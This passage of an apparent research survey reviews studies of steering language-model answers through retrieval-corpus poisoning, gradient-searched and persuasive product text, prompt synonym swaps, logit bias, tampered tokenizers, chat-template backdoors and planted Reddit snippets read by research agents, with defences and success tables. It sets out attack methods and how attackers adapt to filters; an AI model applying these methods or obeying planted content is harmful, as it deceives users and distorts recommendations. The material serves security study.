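The NFCorpus figures overstate how much partial knowledge of a question helps an attacker. NFCorpus questions average only 2.5 usable words once common words are removed, so two words often reveal the whole question. The long SciFact questions, which have at least eight usable words, are a better test. On these, attackers achieved retrieval occasionally when they knew two words (about 20% of the question) and almost always when they knew four (about 40%).

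Sung and colleagues took the four words from the real question, so none of them was a wrong guess. An employee of a printer company could easily guess four words of many customers' questions, but thousands of web pages about printers would contain the same words. In the experiment, the planted documents competed with only a few thousand others. The experiment also measured only retrieval, so it doesn't show how often a model would have based its answer on the planted documents. For 55% of the SciFact questions, the top ten results still contained genuine evidence alongside the planted text.

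Other attacks try to avoid guessing what users will ask. UniC-RAG (Tran and colleagues) groups sample questions by similarity and writes a small set of texts that serve whole groups. Its success depends on how well the samples represent what people really ask. In *PIDP-Attack* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the attacker adds text to every question on its way to the system, for instance through a compromised browser plug-in. The added text steers the retriever to the planted documents whatever the user typed. The attack had an average success rate of 98%, compared with 92% for PoisonedRAG, but an attacker who can rewrite users' questions has far more power than one who can only publish a page.

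### Filters and their side effects

One defense against planted documents that copy the question is to reject documents that repeat too many of its words. Sung and colleagues tested a range of limits and found that rejecting documents with 95% or more of the question's words, with rare words counting more, removed every planted document built from a full question. This did little harm to ordinary searches on SciFact, but it halved the ranking quality on NFCorpus, from 0.267 to 0.134 on a scale of 0 to 1, because a good document on a two-word topic usually contains both words.

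The same limit failed against an attacker who knew only four words. Planted documents still reached the top ten for 78% of SciFact questions and 22% of NFCorpus questions. Lowering the limit to 40% reduced those rates to 5.3% and 0.3%, but it also cut the ranking quality of clean searches to 0.082 and 0.065, so low that the search engine hardly works.

Perplexity filters, by contrast, take little computation but miss text written by a language model. In a separate run, one such filter lowered Divide and Doubt's average success rate from 85.5% to 85.2%.

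### Reading each document separately

RobustRAG, which Xiang and colleagues published in 2024, has the model answer separately from each fetched document and then combines the answers. A planted document therefore cannot affect the answers drawn from the others. The method has a mathematical guarantee that holds if few enough fetched documents are planted.

RobustRAG combines keywords or token probabilities, but a simple vote shows how such a guarantee works. Replacing one genuine document with a planted one can take a vote from the right answer and give a vote to the wrong one. This narrows the lead by at most two. If the right answer leads by L votes, it is certain to win after m replacements whenever

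L > 2m

If all five documents agree, L is 5 and the vote can withstand two planted documents. In the printer example, Ostrel leads by only three votes to none because two genuine pages support no answer. The guarantee then covers one planted document, and the earlier table shows a tie with two.

Zou and colleagues planted five documents out of five, far more than any such guarantee covers, and in Wei and colleagues' tests PoisonedRAG still succeeded 71% to 95% of the time against RobustRAG. Qian used a majority vote over five passages against SilentRetrieval, which reduced its success rate only from 57.5% to 38.2%, even though just one document per question carried the attacker's chosen answer. Presumably many of the genuine passages gave no answer or disagreed with each other, as the pages about pepper spray would have done. Voting over ten passages lowered the rate to 31.4% but took ten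 times as long as an undefended system.

Reading each passage separately also reduces accuracy when nobody is attacking. On HotpotQA, GPT-4o's accuracy with clean documents fell from 81% to 43% under RobustRAG. HotpotQA questions often require combining facts from different passages, which a model cannot do when it sees only one passage at a time.

### Searching again for evidence

ShieldRAG, Wei and colleagues' own defence, begins by discarding documents that share too few or too many words with the question. The model answers from each remaining document separately. For each answer, the system runs a new search for evidence, leaving out the documents already used. The model extracts the well-supported claims from the new documents, writes what it can about the subject from its training alone, and gives a final answer based on both.

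The table compares ShieldRAG with other defences on NQ, using Llama-3.1-8B and five planted documents per question from the mixture of attacks.

| Defence | Attack success | Accuracy with no poison | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 79% | 1× |
| RobustRAG | 58% | 56% | 3.4× |
| Astute RAG | 20% | 80% | 1.6× |
| TrustRAG | 13% | 76% | 2.0× |
| ShieldRAG | 5% | 87% | 4.9× |

ShieldRAG did best, but each figure comes from 100 questions, so its lead over TrustRAG could be partly chance. It makes about nine calls to the language model per question, compared with one for an undefended system. Much of its benefit came from the second search. When Wei and colleagues let that search fetch the same documents again, the attack's success rate rose from 5% to 19%.

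The three defences that held up best all use the model's own knowledge, and these benchmarks suit that approach unusually well. GPT-4o answered 82% of the HotpotQA questions, 90% of the NQ questions and 94% of the MS MARCO questions correctly without any documents. A model can use its training to answer a question about *The O.C.*, but not one about a printer released last month. When Wei and colleagues left the model's written knowledge out of ShieldRAG, the attack success rate on NQ rose from 5% to 14%. That is still low, but the model's training may also have helped it judge the documents.

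These results also show that an undefended model often follows its documents even when it could answer correctly without them. With five PoisonedRAG documents, GPT-4o gave the attacker's answer to 88% of the MS MARCO questions. It could answer 94% correctly from memory, so the documents must have replaced a correct answer with the attacker's on at least 82% of the questions.

### Tracing an answer to its tokens

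A different approach is to look for the words that drive the model's answer. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution*, call their method TRACE. For each fetched document, it measures how strongly each token affects the probability that the model will begin an answer with a stock phrase such as "Yes, the answer is":

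influence(xᵢ) = ‖∇ log P(y | x)‖

Here y is the stock phrase, x is the document, and the gradient ∇ is taken with respect to xᵢ, the vector that represents token i inside the model. If the same influential words appear in several documents, TRACE repeats the measurement with those words as the expected answer. It raises an alarm if influential words also recur in this second measurement.

At a balanced setting, TRACE caught 88% of PoisonedRAG attacks and raised false alarms on 13% of clean questions. In 81% of attacks, the words it flagged included part of the attacker's answer, which would help an investigator find the other planted documents. The check took about one second per question with Llama-3.1-8B and nine seconds with Qwen-3.5-4B.

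A 13% false-alarm rate is a serious problem if attacks are rare. If one question in 1,000 were poisoned, there would be about 150 false alarms for every real one. Chen, Chen and colleagues therefore recommend TRACE only as a first screen. Genuine documents that agree can also trigger it. On 17 questions where at least three clean passages supported the right answer, the false-alarm rate was 39%. TRACE looks for repetition across documents, so its tests do not cover attacks like ToxicRAG and SilentRetrieval, which use only one document.

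### Attackers who adapt

An attacker who knows the defence can often regain some of the success it prevented. Wei and colleagues gave an attacker ShieldRAG's filter limits and had GPT-4o rewrite the planted documents until they passed, with up to ten rewrites per question. The average number of planted documents surviving the first filter rose from 1.1 to 2.3 out of five, and the attack's success rate on HotpotQA rose from 20% to 27%. The attacker never saw the system's final answers and did not plant documents aimed at the second search, so a more determined attacker might do better.

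Qian combined several defences against SilentRetrieval and then adapted the attack to some of them.

| Defences | Success, original attack | Success, adapted attack | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | – | 1× |
| Reranker | 46.8% | 51.2% | +120 ms |
| Hybrid search and reranker | 41.5% | 44.1% | +120 ms |
| Hybrid search, reranker and vote over five passages | 25.6% | not tested | 6× |
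| Hybrid search, reranker and vote over ten passages | 21.3% | not tested | 11× |

Adapting to the reranker alone recovered about 40% of the lost success, but the attacker's program then needed 42 minutes per document instead of 15. The rates of 21% and 26% under combined defences apply to an attacker who doesn't know about them. Qian's adapted attack used the same kind of reranker as the defender, which a real attacker would have to guess.

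Divide and Doubt rose from 2% to 29% against TrustRAG, a larger gain than either of these adapted attacks made against the defences they targeted. Attackers may gain more by redesigning the documents around a known type of defence than by tuning them to one system's settings.

### How far the results carry

Most of these experiments favour the attacker by giving it the exact question in advance and by using a fixed collection, in which nobody removes a planted document or publishes a correction. The questions may favour the defender, because nearly all of them have one correct answer that a model could have learned in training. None of these attacks was tested on a question such as which printer to buy. That kind of question has no single correct answer, so planted text may change the model's answer more easily.

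The success rates also measure different things. Qian's version of PoisonedRAG, which used one document per question and a different model, succeeded 64.3% of the time when a reply only had to contain the chosen answer, and 48.2% when GPT-4 judged whether the same replies really endorsed it. Both rates are well below the original 97%. Results for a single defence also vary between studies. Against RobustRAG on HotpotQA, PoisonedRAG succeeded 91% to 95% of the time in Wei and colleagues' tests and 59% to 74% in Chen, Wei and colleagues'. On Llama-3.1-8B, which both teams tested, the rates were 92% and 59%. The teams judged success differently, which may explain part of the gap.

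The target models are mostly old and small. SilentRetrieval's main target, Llama-2-7B, dates from 2023, and the strongest model in the ShieldRAG tests, GPT-4o, dates from 2024. PoisonedRAG worked at least as well on GPT-4o as on the smaller models in the same tests, and ToxicRAG worked about as well on Qwen3-4B as on the older Llama-3-8B. The newest target in these papers is Qwen-3.5-4B, but Chen, Chen and colleagues used it to test detection and did not report how often the attack changed its answers. Kriplani's brand-insertion experiment, which included GPT-5-mini, comes closer to testing a recent commercial model, but the altered articles only mentioned a brand in passing, and the model could repeat the mention without replacing a correct answer.

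## Experiments that choose or change individual tokens

Most planted documents in the retrieval experiments changed answers by making claims. Attacks on individual tokens can work without claims, by using text that makes no sense to a reader or by changing the model's output.

### Searching for tokens that promote a product

The search begins with a row of placeholder tokens in a product's description. A program swaps them one at a time for tokens that make the model more likely to name the product first. With 30 positions and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the size of Llama-2's, there are 960,000 possible single swaps, too many to test at every step. But someone who has the model's parameters can estimate the effect of all of them at once:

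score(i, v) = (e_v − e_i) · ∇ᵢ log P(target | prompt)

Here e_i is the vector for the current token at position i, e_v is the vector for a possible replacement, and the gradient ∇ᵢ gives the direction in which changing the vector at position i would raise the target's log probability fastest. A high score predicts that the swap will help. The prediction is only approximate, so the program runs the model on some of the high-scoring swaps, keeps one that works well and repeats, often hundreds of times. Researchers introduced this algorithm, called Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), in 2023 to get past models' safety rules. Some attacks on retrievers use similar searches to make documents rank highly.

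Kumar and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Manipulating Large Language Models to Increase Product Visibility*, applied GCG to shopping recommendations. They gave Llama-2 a list of ten invented coffee machines and asked it to recommend an affordable one. They then searched for a string that, when added to one machine's entry, would make the model list that machine first. One target cost $199, and the model almost never recommended it without the string. After 100 rounds it came first, and in one reply the model described it as relatively inexpensive. The other target, an $89 machine that usually came second, took about 1,000 rounds to reach first place.

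These results came from lists in a fixed order. When Kumar and Lakkaraju shuffled the products, the string improved the $199 machine's rank in only about 40% of 200 runs and made no difference in nearly all the rest. It lowered the $89 machine's rank about as often as it raised it. When they also shuffled the list during the search for a string, the resulting strings improved rank much more consistently. Kumar and Lakkaraju assumed that the altered listing would always reach the model. They reported no tests on other models, noting only that GCG strings for bypassing safety rules had worked on GPT-4.

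### A retest with readable text

Xing, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs Reliable Rankers?*, retested the 2024 method on four open models and three kinds of product, shuffling the list each time. If the method had no effect, a target in a list of ten should rank 5.5th on average. With the 2024 strings, the average rank ranged from 5.59 to 6.91 across the 12 combinations of model and product, so the strings did not appear to help. The 5.5 baseline is calculated rather than measured, and the true figure may be slightly higher, since one example has a rank of 11, presumably for a product the model left out.

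Their own search also rewards readability. It builds the text from left to right, favoring at each position tokens that both promote the product and are likely to come next in ordinary writing. When the model strongly predicts the next word, readability counts for more. With 30 added tokens, average ranks ranged from 2.36 to 5.33. Dropping the readability requirement made the average rank worse, from 3.69 to 5.01. Without it, the list of promising tokens changed so much from step to step that the search had trouble converging.

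Some of the resulting text worked like an ordinary false claim. For one novel, for example, the search produced a sentence saying the book had won a major literary prize. For coffee machines, it often produced the same stock phrases about materials and ease of use, which a shop could catch by looking for identical phrases in unrelated listings.

The readable text also worked well on other small models. Xing and colleagues optimised it for cameras on Llama-3.1-8B, where the average rank was 3.37, and got averages of 3.32 to 3.92 on the three other open models. On GPT-5.1 the average was 5.76, which is no better than their baseline, though they describe it as partial effectiveness.

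GCG strings that carry commands show a similar pattern. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) optimised strings on Qwen3-4B to make AI agents follow planted instructions, then tried the successful ones on other models. They worked 22% to 36% of the time on other Qwen models, up to 7.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and less than 2% on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. An attacker who can only optimise strings on an open model should therefore expect little effect on a commercial model from another developer.

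### Garbled strings and persuasive text compared

*GEO-Bench* compared 15 ways of promoting a product, using the same lists and the same ranking prompt for all of them. It used 729 target items, most of them products, in lists of seven to ten. Each score is the number of places the target rose, as a share of the most it could rise:

gain = (rank before − rank after) / (L − 1)

L is the length of the list. In a list of ten, moving up one place is a gain of 0.11. The table gives each method's average gains on two models and how detectable the method was. A perplexity ratio above 1 means the edited description was less predictable than the original. The last column gives the gain on Llama-3.1-8B after removing every edit flagged by either of two filters, a list of promotional keywords and an AI judge.

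| Method | Gain, Llama-3.1-8B | Gain, GPT-4o-mini | Perplexity ratio | Flagged by judge | Gain left after filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and Lakkaraju's search | 0.013 | −0.002 | 8.97 | 100% | 0.000 |
| Xing and colleagues' search | 0.026 | 0.013 | 1.56 | 55% | −0.003 |
| Persuasive addition, written once | 0.053 | 0.053 | 0.69 | 15% | 0.030 |
| Rewrite in an authoritative tone | 0.083 | 0.048 | 0.86 | 10% | 0.043 |
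| Rewrite combining several styles | 0.125 | 0.082 | 0.43 | 31% | 0.015 |
| Persuasive additions, tested and revised | 0.179 | 0.096 | 0.77 | 60% | 0.054 |

The gradient searches did worst, even though they used the parameters of the ranking model, Llama-3.1-8B. Rewrites by a language model without access to the ranking model did better. In the best method, a language model wrote persuasive additions, tested them on the ranking model and developed the most successful ones. This method needed an average of 74 test rankings per product but no access to parameters. It moved 24% of targets into first place, compared with 6% for Xing and colleagues' search and none for Kumar and Lakkaraju's.

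The comparison puts the gradient methods at a disadvantage because they optimised their strings for their own prompts and were then tested on a different one, while the winning method could try its text on the real prompt. A gradient search on the real prompt might do much better, but a seller on a shopping site would not normally know that prompt. The result for Kumar and Lakkaraju's method also rests on only 30 targets, because their software produced valid strings for just one of the five datasets. Xiyang Hu co-wrote both the benchmark and the paper by Xing and colleagues, so the benchmark was not designed to favour Hu's own earlier method.

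Measured gains also depend heavily on how researchers run the test. *GEO-Bench* used another gradient method's original software to score that method's texts and found an average gain of 0.25. The same texts gained 0.05 under the shared test. The two tests differed in prompt format, wording and how they handled product order, and *GEO-Bench* did not measure the effect of each difference separately.

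Persuasive text is harder to filter because it resembles normal product copy. All the persuasive methods in the table made descriptions more predictable than the originals, so a perplexity filter would let them through. The AI judge could usually tell edited text from clean text when given both, but a shop has to choose a threshold for flagging text. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 6% of the original descriptions, the judge missed 90% of the authoritative rewrites. Using a different model to write the tested-and-revised additions cut the judge's detection rate from 60% to 22% and left a gain of 0.081 after both filters. None of these attackers tried to fool the judge, so one that did might do better.

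Persuasive text probably transfers better because it relies on associations that different models learn from similar web pages, whereas a garbled string exploits quirks of one model's parameters. An attacker can therefore test natural text on a small model first. In an experiment covered by Search Engine Journal, Llama-3.1-8B was a good predictor of how GPT-4o would rank products.

*When Optimization Becomes Manipulation* tested a purpose-built defence on five newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and attacks using manipulated content succeeded 4% to 9% of the time. These rates do not measure how well the models would resist attacks without the defence. The defence gives a model a library of experience, and a library built by another model worked about as well as the model's own.

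### Synonyms in the user's question

An attacker may also influence the user's prompt. Some chatbots suggest prompts, some websites publish collections of them, and some tools rewrite a user's prompt to improve it. *LLM Whisperer* (Lin, Gerchanovsky and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the supplier of a prompt could promote a brand by replacing a few of the prompt's words with synonyms.

The researchers wrote questions about 77 kinds of product and listed synonym swaps for each, which could give thousands of versions of a single question. For every version, they calculated the probability that an open model's reply would begin with the target brand or a related word, such as "MacBook" for Apple. They kept the version with the highest probability and collected 1,000 replies to it.

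The largest increase in how often a model named the target was 78 percentage points. For brands that the models already mentioned in 0.1% to 50% of replies, the average increase was only 0.4 to 2.1 points, depending on the model. For most questions, no synonym helps much, but an attacker who can choose which question to publish would pick one where a synonym helps a lot.

Lin and colleagues did the same in a study of 845 people, using six pairs of questions with especially large effects. Each participant saw either the original question or the altered one, along with a reply to it, then said which brand they would choose. The share choosing the target brand rose from 25% to 57% for televisions and from 11% to 41% for parcel delivery. It also rose significantly for game consoles and investment platforms, but not for internet providers or laptops. Participants generally rated the altered questions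 and their replies as no less clear or useful than the originals.

The effect carried over to GPT-3.5 Turbo in some cases. Changing one adjective in a question about gas stations raised mentions of Shell from 10% to 57% on the open model Gemma and from 42% to 90% on GPT-3.5 Turbo. Across many questions, the relative effects on GPT-3.5 Turbo correlated strongly with those on one version of Llama 3 (0.86), but most other pairs of open and GPT models had correlations below 0.4.

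Lin and colleagues suggest that some synonyms work because they often appear near a brand in training text. For example, models almost always recommended Netflix when asked for a "reliable" streaming service, and many web pages use that word about Netflix. The researchers could not find such a link for every successful swap. Ordinary rephrasing can matter even more than synonyms. One model named Instant Pot in 0% of its replies to one harmless-looking question about pressure cookers and in 100% of its replies to another, so anyone auditing a chatbot for brand bias needs to test many wordings.

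*Semantic Preserving Prompt Hijacking* extends this kind of attack to tools that improve prompts. Without access to the model's parameters, the attack searches for small changes that keep a prompt's meaning but alter the model's answer as much as possible. It does not aim to promote a chosen brand.

### Adding a number to a logit

On the output side, whoever runs the model can add a number b, known as a logit bias, to one token's logit. Since probabilities are proportional to exp(logit), this multiplies the token's odds against everything else by e^b. If its probability was p, the new probability is

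p′ = p × e^b / (1 − p + p × e^b)

Suppose a chatbot is about to name a printer, and each brand name is a single token. With b = 2 on Pennick, e^b is about 7.39, and the probabilities change as follows.

| Next token | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Ostrel | 30% | 13% |
| Pennick | 20% | 65% |
| Everything else | 50% | 22% |

Pennick's odds rise from 0.25 to 1.85. The probabilities of all other tokens shrink by the same factor, so Ostrel's stays at three-fifths of that of "everything else". A large negative bias can practically ban a name. If the software always picks the most likely token instead of sampling, and no token is more likely than Ostrel, any bias above ln(30/20), or about 0.41, makes it write Pennick every time.

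The arithmetic is exact for one token at one position, but names often have several tokens. Suppose the tokenizer splits Pennick into "Pen" and "nick". The model gives "Pen" a probability of 20%, and half the time it would continue with another brand, so Pennick starts at 10%. A bias of 2 on "Pen" raises Pennick to 32%, but it also raises the other "Pen" brands to a combined 32%. Adding the same bias to "nick" raises Pennick to 57%. Both biases also apply to unrelated words that contain these tokens, so the chatbot may start writing about pens and nicknames. A name's tokens can also change when it is capitalised or follows a space, and each version needs its own bias.

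The software usually applies the bias at every position in the reply, not just where the model is choosing a brand. If the name were a single token with a 0.01% chance at each of 300 positions, independent of the others, it would appear in about 3% of replies. With b = 2, it would appear in about 20%, sometimes in places where it makes no sense.

A logit bias also applies regardless of what the sentence means. If the reply so far is "the printer to avoid is the", the bias still makes Pennick more likely to come next. Once the name appears, the model writes the rest using what it learned in training, so it may go on to explain that Ostrel printers last longer. An operator who wanted a convincing recommendation would find it easier to add a hidden instruction to the model's input, which can shape the whole answer.

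An operator could also sell this kind of influence openly. *Mechanism Design for Large Language Models* (Dütting, Mirrokni and colleagues, 2023) proposes an auction that works token by token. Each advertiser bids for weight in choosing the next token and supplies a language model that represents what it wants the text to contain. In one version, the system averages the models' probabilities in proportion to the bids. If Pennick's model gave the name Pennick a probability of 90%, Ostrel's model gave it 10%, and Pennick bid three times as much as Ostrel, the chance of writing Pennick would be 0.75 × 90% + 0.25 × 10% = 70%. The proposal is mainly about generating advertisements, which readers know somebody has paid for. A chatbot that used the same method for its recommendations would need to tell users about the auction, because they could not distinguish an undisclosed auction from a secret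 bias.

### Tampered tokenizers

Open models are usually distributed with a tokenizer and a chat template, which arranges the conversation into the format the model expects. An attacker can change either the tokenizer or the template and republish the model without training anything.

A model outputs numbers, and the tokenizer converts them into text. *Tokenizer Tampering* (Divyanshu, 2026) explains that for many open models, the tokenizer uses a file that pairs each number with a string. If somebody changes a string, the model still outputs the same number, but the user sees different text. The security company HiddenLayer, which published Divyanshu's work, demonstrated three such attacks. Each required changing only one string, according to ControlPlane's *Tampered Tokenizers an AI Supply Chain Meltdown*.

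If "Ostrel" were one token, an attacker could edit the tokenizer file so that the token always appeared as "Pennick", which is more reliable than any logit bias. But the replacement would apply to criticism as well as praise. If the real Pennick token also kept its normal text, a comparison could read "Pennick is more reliable than Pennick". NVIDIA points out that common tokenizer software does not enforce a one-to-one match between strings and numbers, so the duplicate would not stop the file from loading. It also notes that the attacker needs access to the file, which is plain text and easy to edit.

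Tokenizers also convert the user's words into numbers, so tampering with one can make a model misread its input. *Training-free Lexical Backdoor Attacks on Language Models* (2023) left the models' parameters unchanged but altered the tokenizer's handling of chosen trigger words, which changed how the models labelled sentiment, recognised names and translated sentences.

Developers sometimes copy tokens from one model's vocabulary into another's, which gives attackers another way to poison a model. *When the Same Coefficients Reach Different Places* (2026) planted a token that left the original model's performance unchanged but took over the output of the model that received it. The attacker can make the token display any text, including a brand name. In one example, though, the receiving model answered an ordinary request by repeating the token for its entire 256-token reply, which would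 break a chatbot without helping to sell a product.

### Tampered chat templates

A chat template is a small program that runs every time a user sends a message. It marks which text comes from the user and which from the operator, then passes everything to the model. In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, Fogel, Hofman and colleagues (2026) created a backdoor without changing the model, by adding fewer than ten lines to such templates. If the user's message contained a chosen phrase, the template inserted a hidden instruction ahead of the operator's own. Otherwise it produced exactly the same text as before.

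The team tested 18 open models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. In one experiment, the trigger was an ordinary request for precision, and the hidden instruction told the model to give plausible wrong answers. Accuracy on factual questions fell from 90% to 15% on average. The wrong answers were fluent and easy to believe. For example, a model said that Nikola Tesla's father had wanted him to become a doctor, when the correct answer was a priest.

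In another experiment, closer to advertising, the hidden instruction was to include a web address chosen by the attacker when users asked for references. The models included it in about 90% of replies when it was meant to be visible, and in 81% when it was meant to go in a part of the reply that a web page would not display. They never included it without the trigger. Fogel and colleagues did not test brand recommendations, but a model that follows an instruction to cite a particular address would probably follow one to recommend a particular printer.

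The effect hardly depended on which program ran the model. The altered files also passed the automated security scans on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing open models. Those scans check for dangerous code, and a template that adds a sentence to a prompt uses only normal features. Filters that check the user's message for planted commands also miss the instruction, because the template adds it separately.

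Many people could be exposed to such an attack. In April 2026, Hugging Face hosted over 1.8 million files in GGUF, a format that packs a model and its template together. Volunteers make many of these files from other developers' models. But Splunk's *Trust at Inference Time*, a survey of published GGUF templates, found that the differences between templates were stylistic or structural and did not look like attacks. Users of ChatGPT or Claude are not exposed to this risk, since OpenAI and Anthropic supply their own templates.

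### Access, precision and visibility

The routes that give an attacker the most control over a name also require the most access.

| Route | Access needed | Precision | Visibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-searched string in a listing | The listing, and the parameters of the target model or a close relative | Low when the prompt or model changes | High for garbled strings, lower for readable ones |
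| Persuasive text in a listing | The listing; test queries help | Moderate | Low, since it looks like advertising |
| Synonyms in a prompt | Control of prompts that users copy or click | Usually very low, occasionally high | Very low |
| Logit bias | Control of the software running the model | Exact for one token, poor for meaning | None in a single reply |
| Changed tokenizer | Control of the model's files | Exact text, wherever the token occurs | Obvious in the file, and often in odd sentences |
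| Changed template | Control of the model's files | High when the model obeys the instruction | Readable in the file, hidden from the user |

Someone who downloads a model can check for the last two by comparing its tokenizer and template with the original developer's. A logit bias on a company's own servers leaves no file for outsiders to inspect, so they would have to ask the same question many times and compare the answers with those of an unbiased version. A bias of 2 would show up within a few dozen replies, but one of 0.2 would only raise Pennick from 20% to about 23%. Reliably detecting that difference would take roughly 2,300 replies from each version, and outsiders rarely have an unbiased version to test. Over a million replies, the smaller bias would give Pennick about 34,000 extra recommendations.

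## Tests on AI search tools and research agents

Outsiders can publish on the web that a commercial chatbot searches, even though they can't access its logits or files. An AI search tool turns the user's question into its own queries and sends them to a search engine such as Google. The search engine returns results, each with an address, a title and a snippet (the line or two of text under the link). The tool may then open some of the pages. A research agent repeats this cycle many times, choosing new queries based on what it has read, and then writes a report with citations.

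Fixed document collections are easier to poison than web search results, because a planted web page competes with everything in a commercial search index, often for a query that the user didn't type. In *Unveiling the Resilience of LLM-Enhanced Search Engines against Black-Hat SEO Manipulation*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026) found that eight of ten popular AI search tools rewrite the user's question. They took spam pages that ranked well on Google for certain search terms and searched again with the rewritten terms. In 98% of cases, the spam page no longer appeared. A document that copies one exact question, like those in PoisonedRAG, would often fail in the same way.

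### The same threads for many questions

Repeated searching doesn't always lead an agent to new pages. Zhang and colleagues at Cornell Tech gave 176 questions to three open-source research agents, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink, all using Google results and GPT-4o-mini. The questions formed 11 groups on subjects such as dating apps, antivirus software and cancelling a Comcast contract.

STORM fetched an average of 28 different pages per question, Co-STORM 12.5 and OmniThink 6. Between 17% and 23% of the pages came from sites where users write the content, mostly Reddit. For each agent, at least ten of the 11 groups of questions had a user-written page that came up for more than one question. OmniThink fetched the same YouTube page for 11 product-comparison questions. STORM found 48 recurring pages about cancelling Comcast but only one about weight-loss supplements. Health authorities and similar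 sites probably fill the results for supplements.

A long thread about leaving Comcast is relevant however a customer words the question, so a search engine can return it for many different queries. Agents that use the same search engine also find some of the same pages. Of the 181 recurring pages that STORM or Co-STORM found, 37 were found by both. But some of the repetition comes from how the team built its groups of questions. GPT-5.1 wrote the questions by rewording a smaller set, so they were probably more alike than real users' questions would be.

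### Thirteen words in a snippet

The Cornell Tech team tested the attack without posting anything on Reddit, using software that intercepted search results on the way to the agent. For each agent and group of questions, the team chose the user-written page that the agent had fetched most often. If that page appeared in the results, the software added a sentence to its snippet, and otherwise it changed nothing. GPT-4o-mini wrote each sentence to promote an invented product or business, and the team cut it to about 13 words. One sentence recommended an invented restaurant called Sol Azteca for Mexican food near Austin. Co-STORM's report listed it after several real restaurants, called it "highly recommended" and cited the Reddit thread.

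According to the abstract, agents cited the planted content in 38–51% of reports. In the detailed results, this range is the share of reports that named the invented business, counting only runs in which the search returned the altered page. The table also gives the share across all runs.

| Agent | Where the text was added | Search returned the page | Report named the target, if returned | Report named the target, all runs |
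|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | One snippet | 60.6% | 50.6% | 30.7% |
| STORM | One snippet | 76.2% | 48.6% | 37.1% |
| OmniThink | One snippet | 57.4% | 37.8% | 21.7% |
| Co-STORM | Three full threads | 35.7% | 52.5% | 18.8% |
| STORM | Three full threads | 75.6% | 40.6% | 30.7% |
| OmniThink | Three full threads | 61.7% | 29.7% | 18.3% |

The unconditional rate for one altered snippet is therefore 22–37% across the three agents, with an average of about 30%. Altering the snippets of three pages raised it to 33–46%.

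Even 30% is probably too high for a single Reddit comment. A commenter can't control which 25 or so words of a thread the search engine shows in its snippet, but the experiment put the planted sentence there every time. The full-thread test avoids this assumption by adding about 130 words to the end of each thread, which was typically about 1,000 words long. The agents named the target in 18–31% of all runs. But that test altered three threads, and the team had to fetch them from an archive because Reddit blocks the agents' usual page requests. Neither test accounted for moderators deleting the comment.

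Results varied widely by subject. When the search returned the altered page, STORM named the invented roadside-assistance company in every run and the invented cryptocurrency in none. Zhang and colleagues suggest that models are more sceptical of an unknown cryptocurrency. In product comparisons the rate was 18% for STORM and 14% for Co-STORM, perhaps because a question about two named products gives little reason to mention a third. Each of these figures comes from only a few runs.

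A second experiment used more varied questions. After moderators of a supplements forum reported real spam of this kind, the team adapted 460 questions from Reddit posts about supplements and promoted a compound that doesn't exist. The search returned the altered page for 21.5% of the questions, far less often than in the first experiment. When the page did appear, Co-STORM named the compound 46.5% of the time, close to the earlier 50.6%. Overall, it named the compound for 10% of the questions, compared with 31% before. The 10% figure is a better guide to how much one page can influence answers across a whole subject.

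Zhang and colleagues also tested some defences. Blocking eight user-written sites would stop the attack on those sites, and it barely lowered the quality score of Co-STORM's reports, from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5, but they doubt that this score captures the loss of first-hand advice. A perplexity filter would do more harm than good, because the planted sentences were more fluent than real comments. Comparing a poisoned report with a clean one didn't help either, because the attack changed so little of the text.

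For OpenAI and Google, the team only counted the sources that the companies' research agents cited. It did not attack ChatGPT or Google's AI search, because that would have meant planting false text on the live web. 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search* opened by linking the result to "tools like ChatGPT and Google's AI search", while Help Net Security's *Using Reddit to manipulate AI search results is surprisingly easy* explains the difference between the citation count and an attack. User-written sites accounted for 12.1% of Gemini Deep Research's 5,157 citations and only three of OpenAI Deep Research's 748. The OpenAI figure suggests lower exposure, but an agent can read a page without citing it.

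### Thirteen models with the same planted results

GPT-4o-mini, which wrote all of those reports, is an old and small model. Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) compared 13 newer models in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* They asked each model 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology, and replaced one or three of the top search results with fabricated pages recommending a particular product or service. They therefore assumed that the attacker had already reached the top of the rankings. An attack succeeded if the final answer endorsed the attacker's choice.

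The team tried six attacks. Hiding commands in a page's code succeeded in 0.3% of cases on average, hiding false claims there in 2.4%, and putting a false claim only in the snippet in 1.2%. The other three attacks made their claims openly. One used a single official-looking source, another used three sources of different kinds that agreed, and the third used a chain in which a review cited an official-looking source and a forum post cited both.

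| Model | All six attacks | One official-looking source | Three agreeing sources | Citation chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 31.4% | 27.3% | 72.7% | 65.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 25.8% | 25.0% | 45.5% | 75.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.2% | 18.2% | 52.3% | 50.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 20.1% | 22.7% | 34.1% | 61.4% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 17.4% | 25.0% | 29.5% | 45.5% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 14.4% | 13.6% | 29.5% | 40.9% |
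| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.5% | 18.2% | 27.3% | 29.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9.1% | 11.4% | 9.1% | 31.8% |
| Grok 4.3 | 7.6% | 6.8% | 9.1% | 29.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 7.2% | 9.1% | 2.3% | 29.5% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 6.4% | 6.8% | 9.1% | 22.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.8% | 0.0% | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Each figure for a single attack comes from 44 cases, so one case changes it by 2.3 percentage points. The averages in the first column include three attacks that almost never worked, which makes the weaker models look safer than they are. An attacker who knew that a tool ran on Gemini 3 Flash would choose the attack that worked 73% of the time.

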